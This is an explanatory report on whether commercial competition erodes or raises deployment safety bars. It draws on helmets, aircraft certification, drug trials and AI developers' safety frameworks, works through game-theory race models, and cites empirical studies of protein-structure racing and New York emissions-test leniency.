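# Do Deployment Safety Bars Rise or Erode under Commercial Competition?

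## What a deployment bar is and how to tell whether competition moved it

A deployment safety bar, or deployment bar, is the set of safety conditions and evidence required before a company releases a product to customers or the public. Airliners, prescription drugs, driverless taxis and advanced AI models all face one in some form. The firms that make these products also compete, and a rival can win customers while a firm is still working to satisfy a safety requirement. Some people who study these industries expect this pressure to lower the bar, while others expect firms to raise it because safe products sell.

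### The parts of a bar

Bicycle helmets have a simple safety bar, set in the United States by the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal agency. A tester fits the helmet to a dummy head containing an accelerometer and drops it about two metres onto a flat anvil, and from lower heights onto rounded and curb-shaped ones. According to CPSC's *Bicycle Helmets Business Guidance*, the model fails if any sample shows a peak acceleration above 300 g, or 300 times the acceleration of gravity. That limit sets the level of risk the rule allows. The level is above zero, and every helmet must carry a warning that no helmet can protect against all impacts.

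The second part of the bar is the evidence. The maker must test at least eight helmets of each size and model. It keeps two at room temperature, chills two, heats two and puts two under water, because helmets get left in cars and rained on.

A gatekeeper, the person or body with authority to allow or refuse a release, then has to judge the evidence. For helmets, the gatekeeper is the manufacturer or importer, which certifies its own product and can sell it without prior official approval, but must produce the test records within 48 hours if the agency asks.

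The last part is what happens after release. CPSC tells businesses that they must report to it within 24 hours of learning that a product breaks a safety rule or could seriously injure someone. A company that is unsure may first investigate for up to ten working days. CPSC staff then work out with the company whether a recall is necessary, and a company that hides the problem risks civil or criminal penalties.

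These parts can change independently. A regulator could keep the 300 g limit but require four samples instead of eight, or drop all testing before sale and recall bad helmets faster. The second change might work for helmets, but it would work much less well for a product whose first failure kills several hundred people.

### Written and applied bars

The written bar is the requirement as a law, rule or company policy states it. The applied bar is the requirement as the gatekeeper enforces it in release decisions, and the two can diverge over time.

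The written bar for helmets has hardly moved since 1998. The Bicycle Helmet Safety Institute's *Documents on the CPSC Bicycle Helmet Standard* lists a single modification, a letter about how to interpret the language on projections. Yet between October 2023 and April 2025, a seller trading as Wisekiddy sold about 19,100 helmets on Amazon that violated the impact requirement. When CPSC (2025) warned the public that August, the seller had not agreed to a recall. For the people who bought those helmets, the applied bar was well below the written one, but a single seller is not enough to show a trend.

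The same market also provides an example of the reverse. In 2018 a laboratory at Virginia Tech began publishing star ratings for bicycle helmets, based on impacts that can cause concussion and that the federal test does not fully capture. Only 4 of the first 30 helmets earned five stars. *Virginia Tech Helmet Ratings Memorandum* (Rowson, Begonia and colleagues, 2025) reports that 167 of 272 had five stars by July 2025, and that manufacturers had used the lab's test methods to design better helmets. The lab then tightened the five-star cut-off from a score of 14.0 to 10.1 (lower is better), which left 38 helmets with five stars. Because makers certify their own helmets, they were free to hold them to a stricter standard than the law's, and many did. The scores measure laboratory performance, so they do not establish how many concussions the better helmets prevented.

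### Four industries

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new aircraft designs in the United States. It decides which rules a new design must satisfy, reviews the manufacturer's plan for showing compliance, oversees flight tests and issues the type certificate, which is the formal approval of the design (FAA, *How it Works*, 2026). Manufacturers compete for airline orders on running costs, range and delivery dates. When the FAA certified the 737-10 in October 2026, Boeing (2026) advertised it as having the lowest cost per seat of any single-aisle airplane in service.

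The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug in the United States. Companies race to start selling before a rival treatment for the same disease reaches patients, and while their patents still have years to run.

States are the main regulators of robotaxis, cars that carry passengers with no human driver. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits to test and deploy the vehicles, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. Robotaxi companies compete to expand into new cities and increase their fleets and ridership.

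Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, usually decide for themselves whether to deploy them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this decision as whether, how and under what conditions to make a system available, so a developer can choose a partial release. Developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies that link dangerous capabilities to required protections. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks these policies, criticizes the companies for both writing the standards and checking their own compliance. The companies compete to build the most capable model and to win the users and investment that come with it.

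### Three explanations for a bar that moves

The erosion hypothesis is that competition lowers deployment bars. A firm that delays a product for more testing loses customers to a rival that skips the testing, and each firm has reason to expect the other to skip it. One anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, predicted that market forces would push firms to release models "even when internally they understand that outsized harms are probable".

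The improvement hypothesis holds that competition raises bars. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that much safety work is hard to separate from ordinary product quality, so fierce competition should lead AI firms to invest in preventing many types of accident. For example, a customer-service chatbot that misinforms customers is both a hazard and a bad product. The article excludes rare catastrophes because it finds that companies neglect the forward-looking research needed to address them. The hypothesis is therefore most plausible where buyers can see differences in safety. Helmet buyers could not judge these differences from price or advertising, and could see them only after someone published star ratings.

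A third possibility is that bars follow disasters, politics and new knowledge, and that competition matters less than either camp supposes. The Boeing 737-10 is a good example. Boeing launched it in 2017, and by the time it was approved, it had 1,555 orders waiting and Airbus's competing A321neo had gained market share, according to Reuters reporting relayed in EconoTimes' *FAA Clears Boeing 737 MAX 10 for Deliveries With 1,555 Orders* (2026). If commercial pressure determined the bar, it should have dropped, but federal law required additional safety changes, including an enhanced system for measuring the angle at which the wing meets the air. Certification also started deadlines for upgrades to MAX aircraft already in service. Two crashes of earlier MAX models, in 2018 and 2019, explain these requirements better than competition from Airbus does.

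The third explanation overlaps with the other two because competition, including competition between countries, can work through politics. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the US health department presented its June 2026 package of drug-trial reforms as an effort to restore American leadership in clinical trials.

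### Evidence that competition was the cause

A bar can fall in a competitive industry for reasons unrelated to competition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic AI risk, points out that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome of a race, so an analyst has to establish the effect of competition in each setting. Three tests help: timing, reasons and comparison.

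Timing is the easiest evidence to check. If a firm cuts its testing the week after a rival announces a launch, competition is a plausible cause, though less plausible if the cut came first. But firms also react to launches they only expect. And when some company releases something every few weeks, nearly any change will come shortly after a rival's release.

The reasons decision-makers give, publicly or internally, are more direct evidence of why a bar moved. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists six developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) whose safety frameworks indicate that they weigh a model's risk against that of competitors' models. Under such a clause, a company could lower its own protections once a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. The clause is good evidence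 that the company expects rivals to affect its bar, though it is no evidence that the company has already lowered its protections for that reason.

Public statements deserve less weight. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) recounts that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of several competing firms voiced support. This is consistent with leaders feeling pushed to go faster than they would like, but they also risked little by saying so. Executives have a motive to blame rivals if they want to ship, and to keep quiet if they cut testing to win a launch. Memos written before anyone expected an inquiry are therefore better evidence than executives' public statements or their silence.

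The most demanding test is to compare a competitive setting with a less competitive one. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, did this in structural biology, where scientists race to publish the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A public archive, the Protein Data Bank, timestamps each project and scores every structure on objective measures of quality. Hill and Stein used what scientists knew about a protein beforehand to predict its structure's citations, then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. Structures at the 90th percentile were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be the object of a race. Teams finished them more than two months faster, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

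Hill and Stein tested whether quality falls with promise because promising proteins are harder to work on. Controlling for complexity changed their results little. They then looked at structural genomics groups, federally funded teams whose mission is to fill gaps in the archive. These groups have less reason to race, since only about 20% of their structures appear in journals, against more than 80% for everyone else. If difficulty were the explanation, quality should fall with promise just as steeply for them, but it fell less steeply. In a separate survey experiment that randomly varied how competitive a project seemed, researchers worked faster and ran fewer quality checks when they believed the competition was strong.

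This is strong evidence that racing can lower quality, but weaker evidence about aircraft or drugs, because a poor protein structure injures nobody directly and no safety regulator reviews it before publication. Later teams also recovered most of the lost quality by repeating the work, whereas the harm from a plane crash can't be undone. Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

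Few industries offer a comparison this clean. The helmet ratings pass the first two tests reasonably well. Scores rose after the ratings began, and *For 5-star head protection, cyclists have dozens of options*, an article from IIHS, a road-safety institute funded by insurers, quotes the lab's director as saying that makers "proudly advertise" their five-star results. But the evidence lacks a similar group of unrated helmets, so some of the gain could be ordinary progress in design.

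### When a lower requirement is not less safe

Even where competition plainly lowered a requirement, the public may be no worse off. A gatekeeper can err by releasing a harmful or useless product or by delaying a good one. Delay also leads to deaths if the product is a drug that works or a self-driving car that crashes less often than human drivers do. With the same tests and products, a stricter pass mark lets fewer bad products through but delays more good ones.

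Drug trials are an example where the change can be quantified. Since 1997, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a drug on one well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence, but the agency's default remained two trials. In February 2026, its commissioner, Martin Makary, and the head of its biologics center, Vinay Prasad, announced that the default would become one, which moved the applied bar without changing the law. Prasad and Makary (2026) calculate in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that an inert substance will pass a single trial by luck 250 times in 10,000, and two trials about 6 times in 10,000 (0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625).

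Whether that difference matters depends on what share of the drugs companies test actually work. Suppose they test 1,000 candidates, of which 100 work, and a trial detects a working drug 80% of the time. Requiring one trial lets through 80 working drugs and 22 or 23 useless ones. Requiring two lets through 64 working drugs and, on average, fewer than one useless drug. The second trial therefore keeps out about 22 useless drugs and 16 working ones, and delays the other 64 working drugs. If 500 of the 1,000 work, a single trial lets through 400 working drugs and only 12 or 13 useless ones, so the case for a second is much weaker.

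Prasad and Makary argue in effect that modern biology has moved drug development toward that more favorable situation, because companies now know far more about how a drug acts before they test it. They cite imatinib, a leukemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 based on blood counts, and whose benefit later appeared in national mortality data. But a drug chosen because it succeeded is weak evidence about the average drug, and the two were defending their own policy. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former senior FDA officials had raised concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy.

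By Arnold & Porter's account of the FDA's draft guidance of June 2026, the agency may accept a weaker statistical result where prior knowledge already favours the drug, but warns that the usual threshold may be too lax where the drug was unlikely to work. The FDA can therefore require fewer trials while raising the standard for the one that remains. It also plans to relieve some companies of animal tests it considers unnecessary. If a newer method predicts harm to humans at least as well, dropping the old test doesn't weaken the safety check.

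The argument from delay can still be abused. One AI developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), allows the release of a model when the expected benefits outweigh the risks that a benchmark has identified, for instance when a model's hacking skills would help trusted defenders more than attackers. Releasing such a model could well be the right decision, but the company that estimates the benefits also profits from the release. A drug regulator is, if anything, biased toward delay, because the public hears about patients harmed by a bad drug but seldom about those who died waiting for a good one.

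## When racing lowers safety and when it raises it

Researchers study races with small mathematical models. These omit most of what happens in an industry, but they require explicit assumptions about who gains from speed, who bears the losses from an accident and what each firm knows about its rivals. Some combinations of assumptions lead to lower safety, often called a race to the bottom, and others lead to higher safety, or a race to the top.

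### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

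A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Enmity ranges from e = 0, where a team does not care who wins, to e = 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the cut gains it εse/μ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the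 chance of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting where the gain equals the cost:

s = μ/(en), or s = 1 if μ is at least en.

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level s = x/k, capped at 1, where k = en − e + 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk. The probability of disaster is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)k) when μ is below k, and kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.

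If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins. It sets its safety at s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. At that level, the runner-up would have to take so much risk to overtake it that winning would not be worth it. The probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is below e. When μ is higher, the probability is that expression plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ).

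Putting μ = 2 into these formulas gives the following chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Lower enmity never increases the danger, because teams that are less bothered by losing will take fewer risks to win. A higher μ also helps. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety. When μ is close to zero, the only equilibrium is one in which teams take no precautions at all.

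Adding teams usually raises the risk. When everyone knows everyone's capability, for example, the leader's average lead with n teams is μ/(n + 1), which shrinks as teams join. Adding teams lowers the risk when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%.

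In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Whether the risk is higher when teams know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the model's parameters. With two teams and both e and μ at 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if each knows both.

The teams themselves lose by racing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which extends the model, gives each team's expected payoff when all capabilities are known. It is the expected safety level multiplied by [1/n + (1 − e)(n − 1)/n]. For two bitter enemies with μ = 2, the payoff is about 0.29 each, compared with 0.5 if both were completely safe. Neither team can reach 0.5 by being careful on its own.

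All of this assumes that safety only ever slows a firm down and that coming first is worth a great deal. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), point out that a firm can also benefit from arriving late, because it can copy the leader's research and knows more about what buyers and regulators want. Where the first-mover advantage is weak, a race to the bottom is less likely. They add that AI development may have no finish line, in which case firms would still want to stay ahead, but no single win would be decisive.

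### Two firms and a testing decision

A smaller example makes it possible to see exactly where the incentive to skimp disappears. Two firms are about to launch similar products, and each chooses thorough or quick testing. The winner of the race gets a prize of 100. If both firms choose the same level of testing, each has an even chance of winning, and otherwise the quick firm wins. The winner's product causes a disaster with probability 2% after thorough testing and 10% after quick testing, and a disaster costs the winner L. The loser gets nothing and pays nothing. One firm's expected payoffs are:

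| Its own choice | Rival tests thoroughly | Rival tests quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 50 − 0.01L | 0 |
| Quick | 100 − 0.10L | 50 − 0.05L |

At L = 200, quick testing is worth 80 against a thorough rival, and thorough testing is worth 48. Against a quick rival, quick testing is worth 40 and thorough testing is worth 0. Quick testing is better whatever the rival does, which makes it the dominant strategy. Both firms therefore test quickly and expect 40 each, although each would expect 48 if both tested thoroughly.

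As L rises, mutual thoroughness becomes an equilibrium once 50 − 0.01L is at least 100 − 0.10L, which happens when L reaches 50/0.09, or about 556. Mutual quick testing is still an equilibrium too, because a firm that switches to thorough testing while its rival stays quick loses the race. Above L = 1,000, each firm's payoff when both test quickly, 50 − 0.05L, falls below zero. A firm would then rather lose than win half the time with a badly tested product, so thorough testing dominates.

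Much of L comes from outside the firm, through liability law and damage to reputation. Askell and colleagues think this is the most plausible reason drug companies, which also hurry to market, have not raced to the bottom. Regulators, courts and customers make drug companies bear more of the cost of a failure than AI companies do.

The game assumes that a disaster hurts only the firm that causes it. If it instead costs each firm L, as when one accident destroys public confidence in a whole industry, the value of L at which mutual thoroughness becomes an equilibrium rises only slightly, from 556 to 625. But mutual quick testing is now an equilibrium however large L gets. At L = 1,000, two quick firms expect to lose 50 each. If one switched to thorough testing, it would lose the race and still face a 10% risk from its rival's product, so it would expect to lose 100.

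In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a similar trap in a model where firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Once the market passes a critical size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though they expect that achieving it will leave them worse off. Splitting the same resources among more firms also shifts resources from safety to speed. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

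A firm without rivals would still have reasons to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the contest for the prize from two other influences on speed, how much firms discount the future and the hazard they impose on others. A monopolist also discounts the future and leaves the public to bear much of the harm if something goes wrong.

### What a firm must believe about its rival

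Between 556 and 1,000 in the original game, either outcome can last, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other. Askell and colleagues express this with four payoffs: a if both firms cooperate, b if a firm cooperates alone, c if it defects alone and d if both defect. In the testing game, cooperating means testing thoroughly. If a firm thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when

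p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

When the penalty for disaster, L, is 700, the payoffs are a = 43, b = 0, c = 30 and d = 15, so a firm should test thoroughly if it thinks there is more than a 54% chance that its rival will too. Raising L to 900 lowers that threshold to 14%, so thorough testing can be the better choice even for a firm that thinks its rival probably won't do it.

The inequality also yields the five factors that Askell and colleagues say favour cooperation: higher trust (p), a larger gain from cooperating together, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from defecting alone, and a worse result when everyone defects. For instance, if a thorough firm that lost the race could still earn 10 from late customers, the trust it needed at L = 700 would drop from 54% to 28%.

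"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" suggests four ways to help AI firms cooperate on responsible development: correcting false beliefs about AI development, doing joint research, opening development to oversight and rewarding firms that follow safety standards. None of these requires firms to stop competing on price or performance. OpenAI went further in 2018, when it promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. Such a promise would end the race at its most dangerous point, but someone has to decide whether the rival project qualifies.

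Industries have tried to organise cooperation themselves, with mixed results. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a US chemical industry programme, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice among them. Observers generally consider the nuclear programme more successful, possibly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can monitor it and impose sanctions, so a plant that doesn't cooperate has more to lose.

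Askell and colleagues acknowledge that dividing firms' choices into cooperating and defecting is too simple. A firm can test a little less than it promised, and a rival may not be able to tell. Modeling the competition as a single game, however, makes cooperation look harder than it is, because firms that meet repeatedly can retaliate.

### Rivals that watch and respond

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that react to each other. Each advances its technology until it decides to stop for good. The more advanced technology determines the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Roughly, a firm compares the percentage by which going a little further would raise its profits with the added chance of losing them all. For example, it would continue if another month raised profits by 3% at a 2% risk, but stop if the risk were 4%.

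Suppose each firm can see immediately when the other stops. Eventually the risk may become high enough that a firm would stop even if its rival had already stopped. At that point either firm can stop first without falling behind, because the other will have no reason to continue. Competing firms develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than this point.

If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, a firm that stops gets no quick response, and racing until disaster can be an equilibrium. When trust is low, so that each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can do harm at first. A firm that will soon learn of its rival's stop loses little by waiting for the rival to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops early.

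*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, models firms that can pause and resume development while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety. As in the testing game, only racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is low, and both racing and pacing are in a middle range. When the hazard is high, only pacing is an equilibrium, and the leader pauses until safety or its rival catches up. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but firms could still get stuck racing even if safety research nearly kept up with the fastest possible development. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm can then build a longer lead before its rival responds.

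This is consistent with the finding that knowledge is dangerous, because the two results concern different kinds of knowledge. Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* learn how capable their rivals are and then make a single choice, while firms in the newer models learn what their rivals are doing early enough to respond. Even knowledge of capabilities can help, according to *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). In its model of states racing for a military technology, public information is usually less risky than private information. Rivals may discover that they are close, or that they are far apart, in which case the leader can relax.

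*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's earlier choices, much as an AI company with a competitor clause in its safety framework might. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and their taste for risk alone did not explain this. A company has boards, lawyers and engineers who could object, so the experiment is better evidence of the temptation to choose unsafe development than of what firms would do.

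Falling behind does not always lead to taking risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states deciding when to use a risky technology, finds that a laggard holds back from using it unless it catches up with the leader, if the laggard has little capability or its relations with the leader are only moderately hostile.

### When speed does not decide the race

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. The testing game is as decisive as possible, because a quick firm always beats a thorough one. Suppose instead that the quick firm wins only 55% of the time, and that L = 200. Against a thorough rival, quick testing is worth 0.55 × 80 = 44 and thorough testing 48. Against a quick rival, quick testing is worth 40 and thorough testing 0.45 × 96 = 43.2. Thorough testing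 therefore dominates, whereas quick testing dominated at the same L when the quick firm always won.

Speed may not decide a race, partly because nobody knows how hard the technology is to build. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) puts the frontrunner's chance of winning, if both countries pause, at 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead and σ is the uncertainty about the technology. With a lead of 1, the frontrunner wins 98% of the time when σ is 0.25 but only 62% of the time when σ is 2. The loser's payoff varies from nothing, when the winner takes everything, to almost as much as the winner gets. The paper argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

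Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that competition can push companies to deploy too early when the first mover gains an advantage, and that this becomes more likely as their technologies become more similar. But a company may also delay its launch to learn from a rival's experience. The delay makes the public safer from that company's product, though people may wait too long for a useful one.

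### Buyers, large markets and self-interested leaders

In the testing game, the quick firm also stops winning automatically if enough buyers can see how safe each product is and wait for the thoroughly tested one. According to Askell and colleagues, this requires that the company know how safe its product is, that buyers be able to find out, and that the harm fall on people whose purchases the company wants.

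AI products can fail on all these counts. Even the engineers who build a large model struggle to predict its failures, and buyers know less. Waiting to see which products cause accidents is a poor strategy if the first accident may be catastrophic. The victims are often not the customers. When a court buys a biased tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, its errors harm the defendants.

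Safety and performance can also rise together. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist firm that adapts it to a particular use. The model treats safety and performance as separate qualities, and the two firms bargain in advance over how to share the revenue. In this model, a suitable minimum safety standard for both firms works as a commitment device and can make both safety and performance higher than they would be without regulation. A weak standard that covers only the specialist can reduce safety.

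*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that the effect of cheaper computing power on safety depends on whether safety or performance improves faster as developers use more of it. A government that subsidised computing power to make AI safer would need to know which improves faster.

A large market can raise safety beyond its borders. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's limits on car exhaust. US law let California set stricter limits than the federal ones, and carmakers met them because they could not give up so many buyers. Other states later adopted the same limits.

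A strict market's effect on safety elsewhere depends on what it costs to make two versions of a product. Suppose a safety feature costs $50 per unit and a firm sells a million units outside the strict market, so including the feature everywhere costs an extra $50 million. If designing and producing a separate version without the feature would cost $80 million, the firm will sell the safer one to everybody. If it would cost $20 million, buyers elsewhere will get the less safe product.

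For AI, this suggests that markets with strict rules will have more influence on how companies train their models than on the safeguards they add afterwards. Training a separate model for each country is expensive, whereas a company can switch a misuse filter on in one country and off in another. Askell and colleagues worry that AI companies would respond to national regulation by moving abroad, but moving does not help if the rule applies to everything sold in a market the company needs.

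A leading firm may want a stricter rule even when its customers don't care about safety, because the rule can hurt its competitors more. Economists call this strategy "raising rivals' costs," a term Steven Salop and David Scheffman introduced in 1983. Suppose a testing requirement would cost a smaller competitor 15 but the leader only 2, because the leader already does most of the tests. If the competitor then shrinks or leaves the market and the leader earns 10 more as a result, the leader is 8 better off after paying for the tests. Everyone else benefits only if the tests make products safer, but the leader would benefit just as much from paperwork that a large firm can handle and a small one can't.

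It is hard to tell from outside why a company asks for safety regulation. In 2018 Microsoft asked for regulation that would make companies invest in reducing the risks of facial recognition. Askell and colleagues explain that a company isn't rewarded for paying for safeguards when neither liability nor regulation punishes misuse. But a company that wanted to burden its competitors could have made the same request. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that critics in 2026 similarly warned that government action to slow AI development might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

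### How much racing costs in quality

The models give little indication of how large these effects are in practice. Hill and Stein estimate them for one field by comparing promising and unpromising protein structures. Their reasoning, which is close to that of the models, is that more valuable projects attract more rivals, and that scientists who fear a rival will publish first stop improving their work sooner.

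The sample contains 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive. Hill and Stein measured promise by predicting citations from details such as a protein's source organism and how many papers already discussed it. These predictions accounted for only about 18% of the variation in citation rank, so the measure is rough.

Part of the 0.7 standard deviation gap in quality may have causes other than racing. The structural genomics groups, which care less about publishing first, also did somewhat worse on promising proteins. Subtracting their decline leaves a gap of 0.4 standard deviations, and other teams finished promising structures over four months sooner relative to these groups. Hill and Stein prefer the 0.4 estimate and consider it conservative, because the genomics groups may compete a little too. They also checked whether the gap arises because careless scientists choose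 promising proteins. Among projects led by the same scientist, the promising ones were still of lower quality, although the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

The most direct test gave a weaker result. When two teams turned out to have worked on the same structure at the same time, they finished about five months faster than other teams, but the quality of their work was not measurably lower. Hill and Stein attribute this to the measure, because scientists rush in response to the rivals they fear, many of whom never appear in the data.

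They therefore compared human proteins with proteins from other species. Human proteins attract more competition, probably because of their medical uses, and teams are 3.3 percentage points more likely to race to solve their structures. An increase of that size was associated with structures that were finished about two months sooner and were 0.2 standard deviations worse. This is good evidence only if the structures of human proteins are not worse for some other reason. Human proteins are, if anything, slightly simpler, which should have made their structures better.

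The survey experiment avoids that problem by assigning competition at random. Among 309 structural biologists, those who read that a rival team was very probably working on a similar project said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who read that they were almost certainly alone. Planned quality checks fell much less, by 3.4% overall and by 5% to 10% for repeating the main experiment or running additional ones. The true reduction could be larger, because only about a tenth of the scientists contacted replied and planning a check in a survey takes no effort.

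The lost quality matters more for some uses than others. A rough structure may be enough to understand what a protein does, but drug design requires a more precise one. About 35% of the structures from outside the genomics groups fell short of the resolution drug designers need.

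## What happens when firms choose their own inspector or regulator

Gatekeepers can compete too. They do so whenever the company that needs an approval decides who will grant it.

When a government requires an inspection but lets whoever needs the certificate choose and pay a private firm to do it, the inspectors depend on these clients for their income. Nearly every client wants to pass, and one who fails can go elsewhere next time, so strict inspectors lose business to lenient ones even when nobody pays a bribe.

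When firms choose their own inspectors, as AI companies do when they pick their own external reviewers, the people a bad product might hurt have no say in the choice. Delegation is different because the regulator assigns checks to the manufacturer's own employees, who do not compete with other inspectors for the work.

### Car emissions tests in New York

New York State licenses private garages, dealers and gas stations to test whether a car's emissions controls work. The state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations can't attract customers by charging less. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) argue in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* that they compete by being lenient instead. Failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return the next year, and a garage that loses a customer may also lose repair work. The owner of a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for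 example, spends over $2,200 a year on service and repairs, about half of it gross profit for the garage. Owners can retest elsewhere, and the state gives them a one-year waiver once they have spent $450 on repairs, which limits how much a station can profit from failing cars and then repairing them.

Bennett and colleagues analyzed the records of 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. They measured competition by counting the other stations within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, which averaged 1.6. After adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage, as well as the year and the area, they found that the pass rate was 0.09 percentage points higher for each additional rival. Since 93% of cars passed, leniency could only affect a small minority, and one more rival meant that a station passed roughly one in every 80 cars it would otherwise have failed. The first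 rival probably had about three times the average effect.

Pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby at 442 stations that belong to police departments, universities, utilities and similar organisations and test only their own fleets. These stations have no customers to lose. If cars in crowded areas were simply cleaner, in ways that age and mileage don't capture, pass rates at these stations would probably have risen too.

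The best evidence of cheating comes from comparing older and newer cars. A mechanic can erase the fault codes stored in a car's computer just before the inspection, but this also resets several "readiness indicators" that come back only after a good deal of driving. Cars from 2000 or earlier may take the test with two indicators unset, and newer cars with only one, so erasing the codes works much better on older cars. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by 0.25 percentage points among older cars and made almost no difference among newer ones. Older cars fail more often, so a somewhat larger effect on them would be unsurprising, but cleaner cars in busy areas would not easily explain why the effect nearly vanished for newer cars.

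Pass rates at new stations rose about four times as much with each nearby rival in their first year as those at established stations. New stations had few regular customers and could not offer an introductory price, and 40% of them closed within a year.

Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure if no station had had a rival within 0.2 miles. That would have added only about 2% to the roughly 2 million failures recorded, although the worst cars pollute many times more than the average one. Earlier studies of an older type of test, in California, Mexico and New York, estimated that stations fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. Local rivalry therefore seems to account for a modest part of the leniency. The 39,000 figure probably understates the effect of rivalry, since a station with no rival within 0.2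 miles may have several a short drive away. Bennett and colleagues do not call their results definitively causal, because stations also choose where to open.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, that changed who hires the auditor.

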